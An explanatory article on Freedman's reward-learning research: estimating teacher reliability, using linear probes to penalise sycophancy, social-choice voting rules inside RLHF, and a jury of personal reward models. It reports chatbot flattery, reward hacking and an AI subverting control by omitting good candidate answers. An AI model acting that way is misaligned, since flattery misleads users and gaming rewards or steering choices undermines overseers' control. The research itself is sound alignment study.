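In real systems, each teacher's β is unknown at first, so *Active teacher selection for reward learning* includes a way to estimate it. The system gives every teacher the same comparison many times and records how often each picks the better option. If one teacher is right 90% of the time and another 60%, the ratio of their β values is ln(0.9/0.1) / ln(0.6/0.4), or about 5.4. Calculating the actual values also requires the difference in utility between the two options.

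In simulations with teachers whose true β values were 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. The researchers call this accurate. The method is usually precise enough to distinguish a careful teacher from a careless one, but not for the finer choices between teachers that ATS is meant to make.

Scale is another obstacle. ATS works with a short list of items and a limited set of possible utilities, whereas a chatbot's reward model is a neural network that has to score any text. Freedman and her co-authors think approximate methods could extend their approach to such models, but they have not tried it. Researchers have had more success at that scale with choosing questions. *Active Reward Modeling* (2025) selects which comparisons people should label for language models, and favours pairs with moderate differences in reward. This could partly replace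 choosing teachers, because the choice formula depends only on β multiplied by the gap between the options. A very reliable teacher therefore becomes informative about the size of the gap when the options are close enough together.

The researchers also warn that estimates of β could be biased against people of a particular education, seniority or cultural background. The system would then ask those people less often and miss their perspectives. They suggest auditing the estimates and setting fairness rules for how a system distributes its questions. The assumption that all teachers share one utility function makes the bias problem worse, because someone who consistently disagrees with the supposedly correct answer will look unreliable even if they answer carefully according to different values.

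When she spoke at Stanford in 2024, Freedman distinguished between teachers who differ in expertise and people who want different things. According to CHAI, she presented active teacher selection as a way to address differences in expertise, but combining different people's preferences needed further work.

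## Sycophancy, disagreement and voting in language models

Freedman co-wrote *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), a 32-author survey of problems with RLHF. The survey separated problems that better RLHF could solve from "fundamental" ones that call for other methods. Freedman later wrote papers on two of the fundamental problems: AI systems can mislead people into approving of bad answers, and a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society.

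### Penalising flattery

A sycophantic chatbot tells people what they want to hear, for instance by praising a weak poem because the user likes it. RLHF can make this worse, perhaps because people often pick answers that agree with them even if, overall, they don't want to be flattered. The reward model then gives agreement a high score. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried to correct the reward model directly, so that people giving feedback would not have to spot the flattery.

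A reward model's neural network produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes an answer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Papadatos and Freedman put together about 400 labelled examples, using 80% to train the weights and the rest for testing. They trained the weights so that the total, S, was positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others.

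In the first set of training examples, a user stated an opinion and the assistant agreed or disagreed. A probe trained only on these would penalise all agreement, including agreement that the Earth is round. The researchers therefore added questions about whether film reviews were positive, and labelled an answer sycophantic only when the user and the assistant were both wrong. Two further sets covered open-ended questions and comments on poems. The best probe classified 94% of held-back examples correctly. It also gave sycophantic answers higher scores on political questions left out of the training.

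The researchers then subtracted the probe's score from the original reward, R:

New reward = R − λS

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a flattering comment has R = 3 and S = 2, while a balanced one has R = 2.5 and S = −1. The flattering comment scores higher under the original reward, but with λ = 0.5 its score drops to 2 and the balanced comment's score rises to 3.

To test the penalty, the researchers had a language model write up to 32 comments on each poem and kept the one with the highest reward. This method, called best-of-N sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. Freedman wrote on the Alignment Forum that they used it because updating the whole model would have made the experiments unmanageable.

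They measured sycophancy by asking a model to comment on the same poem with no opinion attached, then with "I really like the poem", then with "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 judged whether the comment following each opinion was more positive than the neutral one. The chatbot Starling-LM's comments were more positive 70% of the time when the user said they liked the poem and 7% when the user said they disliked it. Without sycophancy, the two figures would be about the same.

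On 300 poems, choosing among more comments widened this gap when the researchers used the ordinary reward from a model called UltraRM, and narrowed it when they used the penalised reward. With a second reward model, Starling-RM, the ordinary reward already narrowed the gap, and the penalty narrowed it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have avoided encouraging flattery because it learned from AI-generated preferences, or because it was too small to pick up the pattern.

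The experiment did not measure whether the comments stayed useful. A chatbot that gave every poem the same lukewarm comment would have no gap, and the probe's training may encourage this, because its examples of non-sycophantic comments on poems were neutral. Full reinforcement learning would also optimize for high scores much more strongly than choosing among 32 answers does, and might produce flattery that the probe misses. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle. Their method also needs access to the reward model, which many developers do not provide.

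The project also found problems with using language models as judges. In a check on 20 poems, GPT-4 changed its verdict 17.5% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the comments, so they asked it in both orders and averaged the answers. *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, a forum post about the work, reports a stronger bias in Llama2, which almost always answered "(B)" when classifying film reviews, even after the researchers switched the labels. Freedman thought further training could probably correct such a judge, but noted that it would take more computing power and that outsiders often can't retrain the newest models.

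### Conflicting feedback as a vote

The sycophancy penalty is based on the assumption that flattery is a fault. When people disagree about what a good answer is, there may be no fault to remove, and developers have to decide whose view counts. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use social choice theory to make this decision. Social choice theory is the study of rules, such as voting rules, that turn many people's preferences into one decision. Russell was also one of the twelve authors, and the paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023.

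Conitzer and colleagues start from the fact that RLHF already combines people's preferences. Fitting one reward model to conflicting judgements produces a single ranking of answers, so developers are using some rule for combining them, whether or not they chose it. Training a chatbot on written principles instead, as in Anthropic's "constitutional AI", leaves open the question of who writes the principles. Conitzer and colleagues expect that choosing participants and rules deliberately would produce fairer systems, more accurate answers to factual questions and wider public acceptance, but they do not test this in the paper.

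The choice of rule can decide the result. In one of the paper's examples, 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

- Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
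- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and passes its votes to those people's second choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs looks at head-to-head majorities. These form a circle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The rule ignores the narrowest win, A's over B, which leaves B on top.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, every method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking either copies one person's ranking or violates at least one of a few reasonable-looking conditions.

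### The voting rule inside RLHF

In December 2023, a few months before the position paper, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that an RLHF reward model fitted with the standard choice formula ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is its average chance of winning a comparison against the other answers.

This happens because the fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted share of wins matches its actual share, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from becoming extreme. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the scores rank the answers by how often they win. The scores in the kidney study also followed this pattern. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, so it describes real chatbot training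 only approximately.

Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 unit for each of the 80% who don't need it and raises it by 20 for each of the other 20%. Including it would raise average utility by 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favor the answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

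Switching to another voting rule would not restore the grant information, because the comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. The same researchers proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Giving more weight to strong feelings is also dangerous because it gives influence to people with extreme views.

Borda count is also vulnerable to near-duplicate answers. Suppose 60 people prefer answer A to answer B and 40 prefer B, so A wins. Now add a slightly worse copy of B, which everyone ranks just below the original. A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins, although 60 people still prefer A to either version of B. Conitzer and colleagues point out that chatbots may often produce very similar answers, so this problem could matter in practice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the candidates in an election are separate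 and fixed, whereas a language model can write a vast range of related answers and changes as developers collect more data.

People can also exploit a rule by misreporting their preferences. If two people rate an answer 6 and a third honestly rates it 3, the average is 5. The third can pull the average down to 4 by rating it 0 instead. Using the median removes the incentive in this case, because the median is 6 either way.

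Conitzer and colleagues suggest where developers could openly apply a voting rule, but do not recommend one rule for every system. Several people could rank the same answers, and a voting rule could combine their rankings before the reward model learns from them. Alternatively, each time someone asks a question, a model could predict how each member of a representative group would rate several candidate answers, and the system could use those predictions to hold a simulated vote. Research on such ideas has since grown, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys how they expose failures in existing training methods.

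### A jury of reward models

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman turns the simulated vote into a working method and adds a way to replace the voters. She is concerned about "value lock-in", in which widely used AI systems hold society to the values of the time when developers trained them. She imagines that if researchers had built powerful AI in 1956 and given it their own values, it would still be applying them today, when people would find them repressive. Retraining would solve this, but developers may put it off if it costs too much.

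Each juror in her method is a personal reward model. Learning a separate neural network for every person would take too much data, so all jurors share a small set of scoring functions, and each juror weights them differently:

R(answer) = w₁V₁(answer) + w₂V₂(answer) + … + wₖVₖ(answer)

The V functions are the shared parts, and the w values are weights that describe how much one person cares about each. Adding someone new requires estimating only their weights, and Freedman cites earlier research in which ten comparisons were enough to do this.

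When a user asks a question, the language model writes several candidate answers. Each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. From time to time, developers ask new people a small set of questions, estimate their weights and add them to the pool of jurors. The shared parts stay fixed, so the updates require few resources.

The experiments in the paper's earlier version, whose abstract Freedman published with the ICML conference, used PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's preferences between chatbot answers. That version's eight shared parts were learned from the 1,029 people who had supplied at least five preferences. The version of 22 October 2026 uses only simulated people, and its shared parts are six concerns from a moral psychology questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

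### Juries from three centuries

For the October version, Freedman invented populations for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries to stand in for future changes in values. Each century had two groups, such as traditionalists and reformists in the 16th. She set the average weights by hand, with some random variation within each group. The AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote the candidate answers, and two fresh copies of it scored each answer from −2 to 2 on the six concerns.

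Freedman estimated each simulated person's weights from 20 comparisons they made. The estimated models ordered 86 to 91% of pairs of answers correctly, depending on the century. This was a favourable test, because the simulated people chose according to the same formula that the estimation assumed, and the method was given the six concerns that mattered to them.

She then assembled 30-person juries, with either all members from one century or ten from each of the three centuries. The juries voted on questions about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft trials, each with ten candidate answers. She drew each kind of jury 200 times and recorded which answer won most often under plurality (the most first places), Borda count, instant runoff and Copeland's rule, which favours the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests.

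The marriage question asked whether marriage should be a lifelong union of a man and a woman with the husband as head of the household. Four of the answers won under at least one rule:

- "Husband rules": he governs the home as a king governs a realm, and divorce is a form of pollution.
- "Husband provides": he earns the final word by supporting his family, but listens first.
- "Equal partners": two adults of any sex share decisions.
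- "Free choice": adults may marry, divorce or stay single, with the same rights.

| Jury | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda count | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | Husband rules | Husband rules | Husband rules | Husband rules |
| 20th century | Husband provides | Husband provides | Husband provides | Husband provides |
| 21st century | Free choice | Free choice | Equal partners | Free choice |
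| Mixed | Husband rules (47% of draws) | Husband rules (41%) | Husband provides (70%) | Husband provides (80%) |

Jurors with different concerns could split. "Husband rules" scores 2 on both authority and purity, while "husband provides" scores 1 and 0, so a juror who weighs only those two concerns, and weighs them equally, prefers "husband rules" by 4 to 1. A juror who considers only care and proportionality prefers "husband provides" by 3 to 0. In the mixed jury, "husband rules" received more first places, but "husband provides" ranked higher on average and did better head to head.

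Across the three questions, all four voting rules chose the same answer in 7 of 9 single-century cases but only 1 of 3 mixed cases. Freedman thinks this suggests the voting rule may matter more when jurors come from different populations. The evidence is thin, and disagreement among jurors cannot be the whole explanation. All four rules agreed on every question for the 20th-century juries, even though rankings within those juries were almost as weakly correlated as in the mixed juries (0.08 to 0.09 on average, compared with 0.01 to 0.06).

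The differences between centuries also come from the values Freedman assigned. She gave the 16th century more concern for authority and purity, so its jury chose answers that uphold them. She acknowledges that the winner for a jury with similar values "largely follows by construction". The experiment shows how the parts of the method fit together and that the rule can change the answer a user gets, but it provides little evidence about how real values have changed.

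### Keeping up with changing values

Freedman also proposes a "sliding-window jury", which recruits new jurors in every round and drops those from more than a set number of rounds ago. She proves a limit on how far its values can be from those of the current population. Only the relative sizes of a juror's weights affect their ranking, so she represents each person as a direction. The distance between a jury and a population is the average distance that the directions in one would have to move to match the other. It is at most the sum of three terms:

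Tracking error ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

Estimation error comes from getting individual jurors' weights wrong after a limited number of questions. Sampling error arises because a jury is only a sample of the people in the window. The last term, staleness, is at most (ω − 1)δ/2, where ω is the number of rounds in the window and δ is the most that the population's values can move in one round. This is an average over the window, because jurors from the current round are not out of date, those from the previous round are out of date by at most δ, and so on. With a five-round window and δ = 0.1, staleness adds at most 0.2.

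A longer window therefore makes the jury larger but more dated. Adding jurors also improves accuracy slowly. At the rate Freedman expects for the sampling term, halving its bound with six shared parts would take more than 32 times as many jurors.

The guarantee has two important gaps. First, it measures values only along the existing shared parts. If people came to care about something those parts don't capture, new weights could not express it, and the calculated error could stay small even though the jury missed the change. Second, a jury with nearly the right values can still choose a different answer. Even when Freedman drew mixed juries from exactly the same populations, the usual plurality winner on marriage won only 47% of the time.

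She also argues that a jury would resist reward hacking, in which an AI system finds answers that score well without being good. An answer that exploits a flaw in one juror's model would still have to win over the others. She has not tested this, and the shared parts weaken the argument, because a flaw in one of them affects every juror who gives it weight. In the PRISM version, all eight parts were small additions to the same existing reward model. If that model gave flattery high scores, many jurors could too.

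Freedman makes a similar argument about AI systems that try to subvert human control. The language model can only propose answers for the jury to choose from, and auditors can inspect the votes for suspicious patterns. But a model that writes all the candidate answers can influence the result by leaving out good ones.

### Whether a simulated vote is democratic

Democracy involves more than combining preferences. People also argue and change each other's minds, decide what to vote on, and remove leaders who serve them badly. They uphold shared norms in everyday life by objecting when someone breaks them or refusing to cooperate with an unfair order. On this view, even a perfect record of everyone's preferences would leave out much of what makes a decision democratic and would soon be out of date.

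Freedman's method partly addresses this objection. Regular recruitment lets the jury reflect changes in people's views, including those caused by public debate. Critics can also inspect and dispute the open voting rule, whereas a single reward model fitted to pooled feedback gives them nothing as definite to examine.

However, the jurors are statistical estimates based on people's earlier answers, so they can't consider an argument, suggest a better answer or object to the question. The operator chooses the jury, the questions for new jurors and the voting rule, and the method gives the public no way to overrule those choices. Freedman warns that without transparency or public input, "the appearance of democratic legitimacy could mask unrepresentative outcomes".

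Her experiment used jurors picked at random within each century, leaving better selection methods to later work. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used a lottery with demographic quotas, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. They selected 145 people from PRISM to match the US adult population and trained language models on their preferences alone. These models followed principles drawn up by a representative US panel better than models trained on everyone in the dataset did. A similar lottery could make Freedman's juries more representative, but members of a citizens' assembly also hear evidence and debate it before they vote.
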